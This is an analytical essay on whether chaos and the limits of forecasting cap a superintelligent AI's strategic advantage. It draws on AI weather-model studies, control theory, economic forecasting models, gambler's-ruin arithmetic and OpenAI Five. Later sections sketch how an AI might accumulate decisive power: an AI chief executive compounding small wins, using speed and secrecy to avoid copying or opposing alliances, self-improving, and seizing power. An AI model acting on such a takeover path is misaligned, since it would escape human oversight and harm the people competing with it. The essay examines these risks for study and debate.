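Machine-learning weather models complicate this result. They learn from decades of past weather instead of solving the equations of physics, and the best ones now outperform physics-based forecasts for up to ten days ahead. Selz and Craig (2023) tested one of them, Pangu-Weather, in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* and found no butterfly effect. Tiny initial differences grew only slowly, as if better data could extend forecasts indefinitely.

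Selz and Craig's 2026 tests covered Pangu-Weather and five other machine-learning models. Some again showed no limit to prediction. Others seemed to have one at about 15 to 17 days, but Selz and Craig traced it to numerical noise. In two models, the noise disappeared when they switched to a different kind of processor. They conclude that physics-based models are still more reliable for studying the limits of prediction.

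*Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) examines four newer models that produce a range of possible forecasts. Errors spread from small to large scales in all four, as they should, but the models reproduced the rapid early growth of small errors poorly. The evidence for this failure is limited because, at a scale of about 400 kilometres, three of the models started with errors already near their maximum, which left little growth to observe. The fourth started with much smaller errors, which didn't grow as expected.

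Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* that one feature of the training data explains both why AI weather models forecast so well and why they get the growth of errors wrong. The data leave out small, fast motions, so the models learn the average effect of these motions on large weather systems but not how rapidly errors in the motions grow.

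The test used a simplified system with 8 slow variables, which stand for large weather patterns, and 256 fast ones, which stand for small disturbances. Neural networks trained only on the slow variables, sampled at widely spaced times, forecast those variables about seven times more accurately than networks trained on the complete data. The networks with complete data, however, reproduced something like the butterfly effect. A similar trade-off appeared in Pangu-Weather, which has versions that advance the forecast by different amounts of time at each step. The 24-hour version made useful forecasts for 9.3 days but showed no butterfly effect, while the 1-hour version showed rapid growth of small errors but made useful forecasts for only 2 days.

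Setting a limit on machine prediction in advance is risky, because the limit may apply to only one method. Hassanzadeh and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that forecasting weather from past data alone would require about 10³⁰ years of records. Today's models do it with about 40 years. The estimate, which people mistook for a limit on all prediction from data, assumed that a forecaster would search the records for a day almost identical to today and see what happened next. Neural networks instead learn general patterns from many partly similar days.

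### Has anyone forecast beyond two weeks?

Vonich and Hakim make the boldest claim against the two-week limit. They started GraphCast, another machine-learning model, from the best available estimate of the atmosphere at each of 732 moments in 2020. They then compared each forecast with the weather that followed and repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make the forecast fit better. This reduced the error at ten days by 86% on average, and by at least 77% in every case.

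For a smaller set of 61 dates, researchers adjusted the starting conditions to fit the weather of the following 32 days. Forecasts of large pressure patterns in the middle of the atmosphere then stayed above the usual threshold for usefulness for 27.5 days, and some skill was still detectable at 33 days.

These forecasts were made in hindsight, because the method requires data on the very weather it is used to predict. Vonich and Hakim present the results as proof that starting conditions exist from which a model can forecast the real atmosphere a month ahead. They don't claim that anyone could find these conditions in time to use them. Still, if skillful forecasts a month ahead were possible in principle, much of the uncertainty that meteorologists had considered irreducible could be reduced.

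The claim's weakness is that the adjustments may have compensated for GraphCast's own errors instead of making the initial conditions more accurate. More accurate initial conditions should also improve other models' forecasts. When Vonich and Hakim gave the adjusted conditions to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21% at four days, where the benefit was greatest, compared with 62% for GraphCast at the same range.

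*Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) makes the month-long claim look weaker still. Vonich and Hakim reduced GraphCast's error over ten days by 76% by adjusting the model and leaving the starting conditions alone, compared with 79% when they adjusted only the starting conditions. We therefore can't tell from a good fit to past weather whether the model or the starting conditions were wrong to begin with.

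Vonich and Hakim then accepted changes to the starting conditions only if they improved both GraphCast's and Pangu-Weather's forecasts. With this restriction, GraphCast's improvement fell from 79% to 31%, while Pangu-Weather's rose from 14% to 21%. This suggests that much of the original improvement was specific to GraphCast. They now say they are uncertain whether their 30-day result shows a longer natural limit to prediction, because the method may have fitted chance features of particular forecasts.

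The two-week limit therefore remains plausible but unproven. Physics-based simulations support a limit of about that length, and even the people who produced the best evidence for a much longer one now doubt that evidence. Defenders of the longer limit still have one good reply, that a simulation can't establish how the real atmosphere behaves. Vonich and Hakim suggested in their earlier paper that small errors may affect large weather patterns less than physics-based models imply. If they are right, a better forecaster could gain perhaps another two weeks.

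### From weather to societies

No equation describes an economy the way the laws of motion describe a pinball. Even for a single brain, Heninger and Johnson don't know whether chaos turns uncertainty about atoms into uncertainty about behaviour. Individual neurons can be chaotic, but some intermediate level of the brain might damp the errors before they affect behaviour.

In simple chaotic systems, the statistics are often predictable even when individual events aren't, which is why historical averages make useful baselines. Heninger and Johnson think a superintelligence could predict such statistics better than people can. They add that in more complicated systems the statistics may change unpredictably, or the system may settle into very different patterns depending on how it starts. Societies look more like these complicated systems, since a stock exchange or a parliament can change its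 own rules.

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematical theory of AI alignment, argued that Barak and Edelman had misapplied chaos theory. In many chaotic systems that stay within a bounded range, the possible outcomes eventually settle into a fixed distribution, whatever the starting point. A forecaster then gains nothing from knowing the present. But wealth and technology have kept growing for a long time instead of settling into such a distribution, and although physics must limit them eventually, humanity seems far from that limit. Kosoy concluded that this leaves AI ample room for an advantage in long-term planning.

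Barak replied that a forecaster can separate the predictable trend from the chaotic part. He argued that a fairly simple baseline captures the trend about as well as anything can, and that the chaotic part is just noise in the long run. He added that complex rules tend to be more sensitive to noise than simple ones, and referred to theorems about functions of yes-or-no inputs.

Suppose a forecaster has answers to 21 yes-or-no questions, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If the rule is to predict growth when most of the answers are yes, the errors leave the prediction unchanged about 80% of the time. If the rule is instead to predict growth when the number of yes answers is odd, a single wrong answer reverses the prediction, so the forecast is hardly more reliable than a coin toss. If distant events depend on the present in the way the second rule depends on its answers, a mind that discovers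 the exact rule will gain almost nothing from it.

Kosoy found this reply suspect unless Barak could make it more rigorous. The theorems are about how noisy inputs affect a rule, and they don't establish that simple rules capture everything predictable about an economy. She also argued that the world's many processes run at different speeds and that the faster ones influence the slower ones. A planner could start from the slow processes and work backwards to what it should do now.

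Population is an example of a slow process. The people who will be 50 in thirty years are already alive, so a pension fund can plan for them now. This supports Kosoy's point that long-range planning is possible, but it also fits Barak's view, since anyone with a census can make nearly the same forecast. A superintelligence has an advantage in predicting a slow process only if the process contains patterns that people have missed.

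Barak's reply is stronger about forecasting than about choosing what to do. A country whose economy grows by 2% a year doubles its output in 35 years, while one growing by 3% almost triples it. The historical average may be an excellent forecast for either country, but a government can't use it to work out how to raise growth from 2% to 3%. If a better mind could work that out, its advantage would increase with time, even if it predicted individual recessions no better than an ordinary economist.

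Barak could answer that the effects of economic policies are hard to predict. That may be true, but the claim needs evidence from economics.

### Does the argument prove too much?

*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* objects that the same reasoning would show that people can't plan either. Heninger anticipated a version of this objection in his pinball essay, where he asks why some people are so much better at the game than others if nobody can predict the ball. His answer is that good players keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the board.

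This objection doesn't refute the logarithmic rule. The rule implies that each further extension of a forecast requires exponentially more precision, but people and machines can still plan within their forecast horizons. A better forecaster's horizon is somewhat longer.

The objection is more serious for the strong form of the argument. Defenders of that form can't just say that people have already found nearly all the useful regularities, because they also have to allow for people to keep making progress, as weather forecasters have over the past 50 years. If human forecasters still have regularities to discover, a machine could discover them first.

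The defenders would also have to show that a superintelligence could find no way around chaotic systems. Chaos theory sets limits on predicting a particular system, but it can't establish whether a plan has to depend on that system. It also can't show how close people are to the limit in business or politics. That requires evidence, such as their record in forecasting political events.

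## The reply that strategy needs correction more than foresight

Heninger's claim that pinball players can't plan what they can't predict is a small-scale version of premise 3. The most detailed objection to it is a reader's comment on the LessWrong copy of the essay. The commenter accepts that nobody can predict the ball for long but denies that this limits anyone's score.

Heninger's calculation leaves out the player, because only the disks can act on the ball after the launch. A real machine also has flippers, which let the player catch the ball and start again. It can therefore be easier to control even if, as Heninger reasons, its added complexity makes it harder to predict. The commenter asks whether a limit of 13 bounces, or 1,200, would have changed Heninger's conclusion. If it wouldn't, the figure of 12 doesn't support the conclusion.

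Heninger says that good pinball players keep the ball out of the chaotic parts of the board, and this explanation helps his critics. Experts trap the ball with a flipper and aim it at a ramp that scores points and returns it to them. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI, says that professionals can go for days without losing a ball and that they stop mainly because of fatigue.

Another reader objected that these players are avoiding an unstable process, not controlling it. The commenter answered that control usually looks like this, and that only a fool gets into a position where he has to perform like a genius. Either way, the player gets a reliable result without a long forecast. But avoidance works only if players can score enough points in the calm part of the board, and some unstable processes, such as fuel prices for a shipping company, can't be avoided.

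The commenter also gives a counterexample to any general law linking prediction to success. Suppose an agent can either enter a world too chaotic to predict even one step ahead or collect the largest possible reward. The agent should always collect the reward, and it can do so without learning anything about the chaotic world. Few real decisions are this easy, but the example shows that an unpredictable environment doesn't necessarily limit what an agent can achieve in it.

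### Speed, accuracy and force

According to the commenter, fast control, accurate prediction and powerful intervention can substitute for one another. A tokamak, a type of fusion reactor, holds a chaotic plasma that would disperse within milliseconds without intervention. Control systems that aren't very sophisticated hold the plasma in place by acting before it has moved far, while its behaviour is still simple.

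A pendulum balanced upside down normally falls over, but Kapitza's pendulum stays up because a motor shakes its pivot up and down fast enough. The motor doesn't measure anything, so this is a fixed plan rather than feedback control. It works because the shaking changes the system so that small errors stop growing.

The mathematician John von Neumann had similar hopes for the weather. The physicist Freeman Dyson's 1988 book *Infinite in All Directions* paraphrases him as saying that we shall predict stable processes and control unstable ones. *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* adapts the slogan to large technology companies, which plan what is stable and, for now, compete in what is unstable.

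Unstable systems are attractive to a controller because small pushes have large effects. If a butterfly could start a hurricane, the commenter argues, then a flap somewhere else could stop one. However, the controller has to know where to push, and nobody has yet learned to steer a hurricane. More practically, the commenter suggests changing tax and insurance rules decades in advance so that they no longer subsidise holiday homes on the coast. This would reduce hurricane damage even though nobody could have forecast each hurricane.

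### Ten steps of a doubling system

Correction can make a large difference in a system that doubles any deviation from its target at every step. If a planner measures the starting state to within 0.01, chooses a fixed plan and makes no corrections, the error can reach 0.02 after one step, 0.04 after two and 10.24 after ten.

Now suppose the planner measures the system again at every step, still only to within 0.01, and cancels whatever deviation it finds. Each correction leaves an error of up to 0.01, because the planner can't detect anything smaller, and that error doubles to at most 0.02 before the next correction. The deviation therefore never exceeds 0.02, even over a million steps.

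If the planner corrects only every fifth step, the error has time to double five times and reaches 0.32. In general, if ε is the measurement error, g is the growth factor per step and k is the number of steps between corrections, the largest deviation is:

ε × g^k

The table compares this planner with one whose measurements are a thousand times more accurate:

| Steps between corrections | Largest deviation, measuring to 0.01 | Largest deviation, measuring to 0.00001 |
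|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 0.00002 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.00004 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 0.00032 |
| 10 | 10.24 | 0.01 |
| 20 | 10,486 | 10.5 |

A thousandfold improvement in accuracy lets the planner wait about ten more steps between corrections. Forecasting follows the same logarithmic rule, but a planner can make up for poor instruments by correcting more often.

A one-step delay in receiving measurements or carrying out orders also gives the error one more step to grow. The planner therefore has to predict only from its latest measurement until its next correction takes effect, a period that can be far shorter than its goal horizon.

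People rely on such short delays all the time. *The Predictioneer's Predicament* (2020) gives the example of a batter, whose brain anticipates where the ball will be a moment later and directs the swing there. In such feats, the delay between prediction and action is usually very short. A chief executive faces a longer delay, because a decision may have to pass through a board, a budget and a supplier before it affects anything.

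### How much information control requires

Control theory has an exact version of this condition. Tatikonda and Mitter (2004), in *Control under communication constraints*, studied a controller that receives its measurements over a limited channel, and calculated bounds on the rate it needs for different objectives. Nair, Evans and colleagues, in *Feedback Data Rates for Nonlinear Systems*, asked for the lowest rate that can stabilise a given system. Their answer, known as a data-rate theorem, is:

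R > Σ log₂|η|

R is the average number of bits the controller receives per step. Each η is the factor by which the system stretches small deviations in one direction. The sum leaves out directions in which deviations shrink on their own.

When a system's deviations double at each step, the controller needs more than log₂ 2 = 1 bit per step. Suppose the controller has narrowed the state to an interval of width 1. After one step, the interval doubles to width 2. A one-bit message can identify which half contains the state, which brings the width back to 1. One bit per step therefore only keeps the uncertainty constant, and the controller needs slightly more to reduce it. In Heninger's pinball machine, where each bounce multiplies errors by at least 5, a device that could nudge the ball after every bounce would need at least 2.3 bits per bounce.

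This rate doesn't depend on how long the control has to last. A planner using a fixed plan to keep the doubling system on target for 100 steps would have to know the starting state about 2¹⁰⁰ times more precisely than the accuracy it wants at the end. It would need those 100 extra binary digits before the first step. A controller using feedback needs about the same total information, but it can collect it a bit or so at a time. The growth of errors even helps, because it magnifies tiny details until an ordinary instrument can detect them.

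The commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how far control depends on prediction. One claimed that anyone with even slight influence over a chaotic system could, with some finite precision, largely control it for as long as they like. Another replied that nobody can control a system beyond their ability to predict it. Both are partly right, because a controller has to predict the effects of its actions up to the next measurement, but it can repeat this short prediction forever.

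The planner doesn't need to know in advance how fast errors will grow. *Stabilizing a system with an unbounded random gain using only a finite number of bits* (2018) describes a strategy that uses observations sent over a limited channel to stabilise a system whose growth varies unpredictably.

These results should be applied to companies or countries with caution. Nair and colleagues assume that the controller knows the system's dynamics and has actions that can bring the system to the target. They don't offer their scheme as a practical method, which would also have to consider performance, robustness and complexity. *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) adds that keeping a nonlinear system's state near a point is a fundamentally different problem from stabilising the system globally. By analogy, a company that can keep a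 healthy business steady may not be able to rescue a failing one.

The data-rate theorem also gives only the minimum rate of information a controller needs for stability. Control theorists have shown that a controller can suppress disturbances only as well as the information it receives beyond this minimum allows. Two chief executives may both know enough to keep their companies solvent, but the better informed one still gets better results.

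### When short-range forecasts are worth more

The economist Kenneth Arrow was a military weather forecaster during the Second World War. Some of his colleagues had to predict the weather a month ahead, and the statisticians among them found that these forecasts were no better than chance. When the forecasters asked to stop, the reply was that the commanding general knew the forecasts were no good but needed them for planning.

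How much does a planner need such forecasts? Millner and Heyen (2021), in *Prediction*, built an economic model to find out. Millner and Heyen set it out in detail in a 2018 working paper. In every period, a decision-maker chooses a number, such as a firm's output. Some level of output would be best under current conditions, but the best level keeps changing for reasons outside her control. Her loss in each period has two parts:

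- **Poor fit:** half the square of the distance between her choice and the best level.
- **Adjustment:** ½α times the square of the change from her previous choice, where α sets how costly it is to change course.

The adjustment cost depends on the square of the change, so sudden changes are expensive. Raising output by 10 units at once costs 50α, while raising it by 1 unit in each of ten periods costs 5α in total. This assumption favours long-range forecasts, because early warning allows changes to be spread out.

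In every period, the decision-maker receives new forecasts for all future periods. She might get a rough forecast of conditions ten years away, then a new one each year until those conditions arrive. Millner and Heyen can vary the accuracy at each distance separately, so they can compare the value of long-range and short-range forecasts.

Her best policy is a weighted average of her previous choice and the levels she expects to be best now and in each future period. When α is 3 and future losses are discounted by 5% per period, her previous choice gets 58% of the weight and the current period gets 19%. The weight falls by about 45% with each further period, so conditions ten periods ahead get about 1/400 as much weight as current ones. Adjustment costs are already high at this α, and Millner and Heyen calculate that she follows only about a tenth of the variation in the best choice.

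The value of a forecast also depends on the other forecasts she has and will get, including better forecasts of the same events later. When Millner and Heyen ignore those other forecasts and consider one small improvement at a time, long-range accuracy can look more valuable than short-range accuracy, because the distant future is more uncertain and early warning makes adjustment cheaper.

To include this effect, they give her a fixed amount of accuracy to divide among forecasts at different distances. She puts most of it into forecasts one to four periods ahead and very little into those beyond ten periods, even if adjustment is extremely costly. Accurate short-range forecasts let her correct earlier mistakes as the events approach. If adjustment costs nothing, short-range forecasts completely replace long-range ones.

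"Short-range" has no fixed length in this model. A period is the time between forecast updates, which might be a day for weather or three months for inflation. Four periods would be a year for a shop that gets useful new information every quarter, but 20 years for a planner who gets it every five years.

Millner and Heyen acknowledge two important limits of their model. The harm from a poor choice depends only on how far it is from the best one, so the model leaves out bankruptcy, war and conditions in which mistakes are especially dangerous. The decision-maker also can't influence her environment. They think the model suits a town adapting to climate change but not the world's efforts to limit it, because those efforts change the climate. By the same reasoning, it fits an ordinary firm better than an AI trying to dominate its rivals.

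The model also assumes that the best choice in one period carries no information about the best choice in another. Millner and Heyen need this assumption to separate the effects of forecasts at different time horizons. But real economies have slow trends, and someone who discovers one learns about many future years, so the model may undervalue such discoveries.

Within these limits, the model is evidence against premise 3. Good strategy over many periods can depend mainly on forecasting well a few periods ahead. This would make AI's short-range skill more valuable for long-range goals than Barak and Edelman's argument suggests. But it doesn't show that the firm with the AI chief executive would win, because the human chief executive can also get short-range forecasts from AI advisers.

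### Where correction fails

Some decisions can't be corrected. *Flexible decision-making and short-term forecasts* (American Economic Association, 2021) contrasts Millner and Heyen's planners with farmers, who choose their crops at the start of the season and can't change them two months later if the weather is bad. Farmers therefore need a forecast for the season. An AI that openly tried to seize power would be in a similar position, since people who defeated the attempt would probably not let it try again.

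Strategists can sometimes make a decision easier to reverse. A retailer that isn't sure about a new kind of shop can rent one building before it buys fifty. This usually has drawbacks, because renting may be more expensive than owning and a rival may expand while the retailer waits. Finding ways to keep options open with smaller drawbacks may be one of the more useful applications of extra intelligence.

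Slow results also limit correction. If a government changes how schools teach five-year-olds to read, it has to wait about 20 years to see the effect on their earnings. It can revise the policy every month, but without new information about the results, the revisions are guesses. Only measurements that carry information about the outcome shorten the interval in the formula.

A planner may also see a problem clearly but lack the means to fix it. Suppose each correction in the doubling system can remove at most 0.1 of the deviation. If the planner corrects at every step, the deviation never exceeds 0.02. But if the planner waits five steps and the deviation reaches 0.32, a correction reduces it only to 0.22. The deviation then doubles to 0.44, and the next correction leaves 0.34, which doubles to 0.68. Once the deviation exceeds 0.2, the planner can't recover, however accurate its measurements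 are, so it needs enough foresight to act before then.

A reader of the pinball essay similarly argued that, in the board game Go, even an infinitely intelligent player would lose to an average person who started with enough extra stones. Another reader replied that AI only has to beat people, not physics, and that people are trying to give AI systems as many stones as they can. Access to money, laboratories and computer networks can therefore matter as much as intelligence, and people can decide how much access to give AI.

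Unlike a thermostat, a strategist has rivals who also correct their course. A competitor can match a price cut the next morning. One LessWrong commenter gave the example of an election campaign. Anyone can predict tomorrow's polls fairly well from today's, so extra intelligence adds little to each short forecast. Money and information might matter more, and an intelligent campaigner could acquire both, but this takes time.

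Speed can be a decisive advantage against a rival who also corrects. A robot from the Ishikawa laboratory in Japan plays rock-paper-scissors with a high-speed camera and a fast mechanical hand. It sees its opponent's hand taking shape and responds in time, so it doesn't need to guess the choice. An AI that reviews a company's position every minute might similarly outperform a board that meets every month, even if the AI forecasts no better. The advantage would be smaller in industries where the delay comes from building a factory or waiting for a court, because faster decisions don't shorten those delays.

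### Money, knowledge and allies

When a goal is decades away, a planner needs something to measure in the meantime. Money, knowledge and allies are obvious candidates, because they are useful for almost any long-term goal and the planner can at least estimate them this year. A planner that keeps gaining all three doesn't need to know exactly how it will use them later.

In his exchange with Kosoy, Barak proposed defining long-term strategy more precisely by listing measures that people can evaluate in the short term and that may correlate with long-term success. A strategy would then be purely long-term if no combination of improvements in these measures could explain it. Selling at a loss to gain market share isn't purely long-term by this test, because the growth in market share explains it.

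Kosoy agreed only in part, and suggested making the idea rigorous with algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Some limit on complexity seems necessary, because with enough measures and a complicated enough formula for combining them, somebody could explain almost any strategy after the fact.

Kosoy's point about working backwards from slow processes to fast ones shows where useful measures might come from.

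Suppose a city wants more of its people to live near railway stations in 30 years:

1. Where people live in 30 years depends on where builders put up homes over the next ten.
2. Where builders put up homes depends on land prices and planning rules over the next few years.
3. The city can change the planning rules this year.

The city needs to know roughly how each process responds to the faster one below it, but it doesn't have to forecast individual sales or families' moves. It can also check its plan along the way. If builders haven't applied for permits near the stations after two years, for example, something is wrong.

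This works only as long as the links between the processes hold. If most people start working from home, living near a station may lose its appeal, and the permits will no longer be a good guide to where people will live in 30 years. A planner who understands the links better can notice such a change sooner or choose a more reliable measure. Extra intelligence might therefore help with a 30-year goal even if nobody can forecast 30 years ahead.

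Barak and Edelman can accept much of this. If people can check progress towards a long-term goal with short-term measures, they can choose the measures themselves and use short-term AI to pursue them. Premise 3 would then be false, but long-term AI still wouldn't have much of an advantage. The critics must also argue that some good strategies depend on judgements that no measure available to people captures.

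Kosoy believes something like this because even short-term goals can be hard to specify. Barak considers hacking fairly well specified, since experts catalogue and score security flaws and anyone can test whether an attack works. Kosoy answered that fully specifying what secure software should do would often take a colossal effort, and that a program proved correct can still be compromised through the hardware it runs on. She expects worse problems outside software, and asks how anyone could verify that defences against biological attack are foolproof.

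Business measures can mislead in the same way. A company can increase this year's cash by selling patents it will need in five years. An experienced chief executive or a competent AI adviser would probably notice that mistake. It is harder when every available measure looks good and only the AI chief executive sees a reason to change course. The board would then have to decide whether to trust the AI before the results could show who was right.

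## The reply that repeated short-term wins add up to decisive power

A board has to take an AI chief executive's strategy on trust only until it produces results. If the AI kept winning short contests, such as product launches and bids for contracts, everyone could see the results, and it might become dominant without anybody having to judge a ten-year plan.

One reader of Barak and Edelman's essay argued that you often need to be only "one step ahead" of your adversary to win everything at stake in a market or a war. An army that can forecast the weather one day further ahead than its enemy may gain a major advantage. An investor who predicts prices slightly better than everyone else can place large bets, partly with borrowed money, and make a fortune.

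The reader argues that a slight lead in forecasting can produce a large lead in results. If two builders bid for the same contract, the one who bids 1% less may get all the work. Chaos theory doesn't contradict this, because it limits how far ahead an army can forecast but doesn't determine how much the army gains by forecasting one day further than its enemy.

Better weather forecasting helped the Allies greatly in June 1944. Their forecasters expected a short break in the storms over the English Channel, and the Allies landed in Normandy during it. German forecasters had far fewer observations from the Atlantic and expected the bad weather to last, so Field Marshal Erwin Rommel had gone home to Germany. The Allies' lead came more from better data than from cleverer forecasters, and it mattered so much only because they already had an invasion fleet waiting.

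### How a small edge wins a long contest

The reply depends on small advantages adding up, and a classic problem in probability, the gambler's ruin, shows when they do. Two sides play rounds for one unit at a time until one of them has all 100 units. If a side starts with i units and wins each round with probability p, its chance of taking everything is:

(1 − r^i) / (1 − r^100), where r = (1 − p) / p

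The formula comes from comparing neighbouring positions. After the next round, a side with i units will have either i + 1 or i − 1. Its chance of victory is therefore p times the chance from i + 1, plus (1 − p) times the chance from i − 1. Rearranging this shows that each extra unit adds r times as much to the chance of victory as the unit before it. For the stronger side, r is less than 1, so its first few units add the most.

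| Chance of winning each round | Chance of taking everything from 50 units | Chance of taking everything from 5 units |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 5% |
| 51% | 88% | 18% |
| 55% | Over 99.99% | 63% |

A side with a 51% chance of winning each round wins the whole contest 88% of the time if both sides start with equal resources. Good and bad luck mostly cancel out over many rounds, while the small edge keeps adding up. A side that starts with only 5 units is much more likely to lose, because a short run of bad luck can use them up before its edge has much effect. An AI with few resources of its own would be in this position, although a 55% chance of winning each round would still make it the favourite against a rival with 19 times as much.

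The game takes a long time to finish. If each side starts with 50 units, it lasts about 1,900 rounds on average when the stronger side has a 51% chance of winning each round, and about 500 when it has a 55% chance. Suppose the AI chief executive wins 51% of its contests with the human one. At one contest every working day, it would need seven or eight years on average to take everything. At one a month, there would be only 120 contests in ten years. The AI would then be ahead by an average of 2.4 units, with a better than one-in-three chance of being behind.

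Larger stakes finish the contest sooner, but they waste most of the edge:

| Units staked per round | Chance of taking everything at 51% per round | Chance at 55% per round | Average number of rounds at 51% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | Over 99.99% | 1,900 |
| 5 | 60% | 88% | 99 |
| 10 | 55% | 73% | 25 |
| 50 | 51% | 55% | 1 |

The reader's remark about large bets therefore needs a qualification. A slight edge can make someone very rich, but only through many bets that are each small compared with what they own. If an investor wins 55% of her even-money bets, 1,000 bets typically bring 550 wins and 450 losses. If she stakes 10% of her wealth each time, she finishes with about 150 times what she started with. If she stakes 20%, she finishes with 13% less, because making up a 20% loss takes a 25% gain. If she stakes 40%, she loses practically everything.

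The weaker side should try to settle the matter in a few large contests rather than many small ones, because luck counts for more when there are fewer rounds. People who feared that an AI was slowly outcompeting them might therefore do better to force a single decisive confrontation early than to keep losing 51 of every 100 rounds.

### Growth and copying

In the gambler's ruin, one side can gain only what the other loses, but companies and countries can also pull ahead by growing faster. If two firms start with equal resources, and one grows by 20% a period and the other by 10%, the faster firm has about 77.5 times as much after 50 periods. If the faster firm starts with a hundredth of its rival's resources, it catches up after 53 periods.

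This assumes that the rival never learns anything from the leader. In practice, competitors hire each other's staff, take each other's products apart and read each other's patents. Suppose that in each period the rival closes a fixed share, c, of the gap, measured in logarithms. If c is a tenth and the leader has twice as much, copying alone would reduce the ratio from 2 to about 1.87. The leader's faster growth keeps reopening the gap, and the ratio settles at:

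(1.2 / 1.1)^(1/c)

| Share of the gap the rival closes each period | Leader's advantage after 50 periods | Advantage in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 times | Grows without limit |
| 2% | 16 times | 77.5 times |
| 5% | 5 times | 5.7 times |
| 10% | 2.4 times | 2.4 times |
| 20% | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |

If rivals copy the leader even slowly, its advantage levels off instead of growing forever. Copying also makes alliances against the leader far more effective. A leader with 2.4 times the resources of each rival has less than any three of them combined, while a leader with 77.5 times as much has more than 77 of them combined.

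An AI might escape this arithmetic if each gain raised its rate of growth. Barak and Edelman doubt that this could go very far. In their Claim 3, they suggest there may be basic limits on how well an AI can perform with a given amount of data and computing power. If so, an AI couldn't keep improving itself just by rewriting its own code, and would have to acquire more hardware.

A commenter agreed that AI can't improve itself without limit but thought the limits might be far off. The commenter gave what they called a conservative estimate that doubling research effort cuts the computing power needed for a given result to a quarter. The same machines could then do four times as much work, including further research. The commenter thought this was easily enough for explosive growth until returns started to diminish much faster. On this view, a rival that copied a tenth of the gap each period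 might still fall further behind, because the leader's growth rate would keep rising.

### What accumulation requires

Small wins add up to decisive power only under fairly demanding conditions:

- The winner can keep its gains and convert them into strength in the next contest. Money usually meets this condition, while a chess title mostly doesn't.
- There are many separate contests. Ten investments that all depend on the same forecast of interest rates are closer to one contest than to ten.
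- The winner never has to risk everything on one contest.
- Rivals can't copy its methods quickly.
- Rivals don't combine against it.

Many firms and states have had a small, lasting edge over their rivals, and none has taken over the world. At least one of these conditions usually fails. Competitors copy successful retailers' shops, and neighbours form alliances against ambitious states. Critics of Barak and Edelman therefore need a reason to think that AI would meet the conditions more often than people have. One possible reason is speed, since a system that acts a thousand times faster can fit far more contests into a year. Another is secrecy, since a software company can easily see a rival's product but not the AI that designed it.

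### Short rewards in a long game

Researchers can use video games to test directly whether an AI that looks only a little way ahead can win a much longer contest. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, the first AI system to defeat the world champions at an esport. In Dota 2, two teams of five defend their bases, and the first to destroy a particular structure in the other's base wins. Players also collect gold, which buys equipment that makes them stronger, so early gains help produce later ones. OpenAI Five makes around 20,000 decisions in a game of about 45 minutes, compared with about 80 moves in a game of chess.

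In training, the system gave distant rewards less weight than immediate ones. Each step into the future multiplied a reward's weight by a discount factor, γ, slightly below 1. Berner and colleagues define the system's horizon as:

H = T / (1 − γ)

T is the game time per step, 0.133 seconds. When γ is 0.9993, the horizon is about three minutes. A reward three minutes away then has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one, and a victory 45 minutes away has about one three-millionth. An agent trained this way has almost no direct incentive to choose opening moves that help it win the game.

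It can still learn to play the opening well because OpenAI's team rewarded it for things like collecting resources as well as for winning. The team chose these extra rewards using its own knowledge of the game, and found that they were important for successful training. A horizon of minutes was therefore enough for a game several times longer, but only because people had supplied good measures of progress. Barak expects companies to use AI in much the same way, with people choosing the measures and AI improving performance on them.

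Looking further ahead still helped, with diminishing returns. Berner and colleagues took an agent trained with a three-minute horizon and continued its training with longer ones, the longest between 6 and 12 minutes, and it won more games. *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (2019) gives the system's discount factor as 1 − 1/6300, or a horizon of 14 minutes by the same formula. At that horizon, a victory 45 minutes away has about 4% of the weight of an immediate reward, which is small but no longer negligible.

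In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat OG, the reigning world champions, by two games to none. OpenAI then let the public play against it for four days, and it won 99.4% of 7,257 games, or 99.0% if we exclude the 3,140 games that human players abandoned. Twenty-nine teams beat it 42 times in total, so at least one team did so more than once. That team may have found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly. If other teams could have copied the method, OpenAI Five's win rate might have been lower after four months than after four days.

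Changes in the system's play during training also illustrate the danger of large stakes. Early versions preferred big group fights to building up resources. They won in under 20 minutes if the first fights went well, but if they fell behind, they had no way to recover and lost slowly. Later versions applied pressure when ahead, and avoided fights and gathered resources when behind.

OpenAI Five may have won partly by being quick. It reacted to events in 217 milliseconds on average, while people typically take about 250 to react to something they see. Berner and colleagues couldn't find reliable figures for professional players, though. OpenAI Five also received all the available information at every step, whereas a person has to click around the map to find it.

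The same question arose over AlphaStar, which reached professional level at the strategy game StarCraft II in the same year. StarCraft players command large numbers of units, so Berner and colleagues regard actions per minute as the key measure of dexterity there. Critics said AlphaStar's early success came partly from controlling its units faster and more precisely than people can. If they were right, its victories are weaker evidence that AI is better at strategy. The victories would still support the reply about small wins just as well, because a side that wins every skirmish through speed may never need the better strategy.

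The design of these games meets some of the conditions for accumulation. Dota 2 has exactly two teams, so nobody can form an alliance against the leader. Its rules don't change during a match, and a player who loses can start again. OpenAI Five also played a simplified version, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes and hand-written rules for buying equipment. Berner and colleagues suggest that their methods could work for any two-sided contest that developers can simulate in hundreds of thousands of parallel copies, but nobody can simulate the software industry or a war that way.

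The board game Diplomacy is closer to politics, because its seven players negotiate alliances and can betray each other. Cicero, an AI system that Meta announced in 2022, played it at a human level. Barak said at the time that Cicero's planning component planned no further ahead than AlphaZero's, and that the main innovation was combining such a component with a language model. Skill at forming alliances may therefore not require unusual foresight, and that skill would help an AI keep its rivals from uniting.

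OpenAI's follow-up shows how quickly a lead can disappear when others have the method. After the match against OG, the team used the final version of its code to train a second agent from scratch. This took two months and about a fifth of the computing power used for OpenAI Five. The new agent won over 98% of its games against the old one. An outside rival without the code would have needed longer, but once somebody has solved the hard problems, a successor may overtake any leading AI with relatively little time and computing power.

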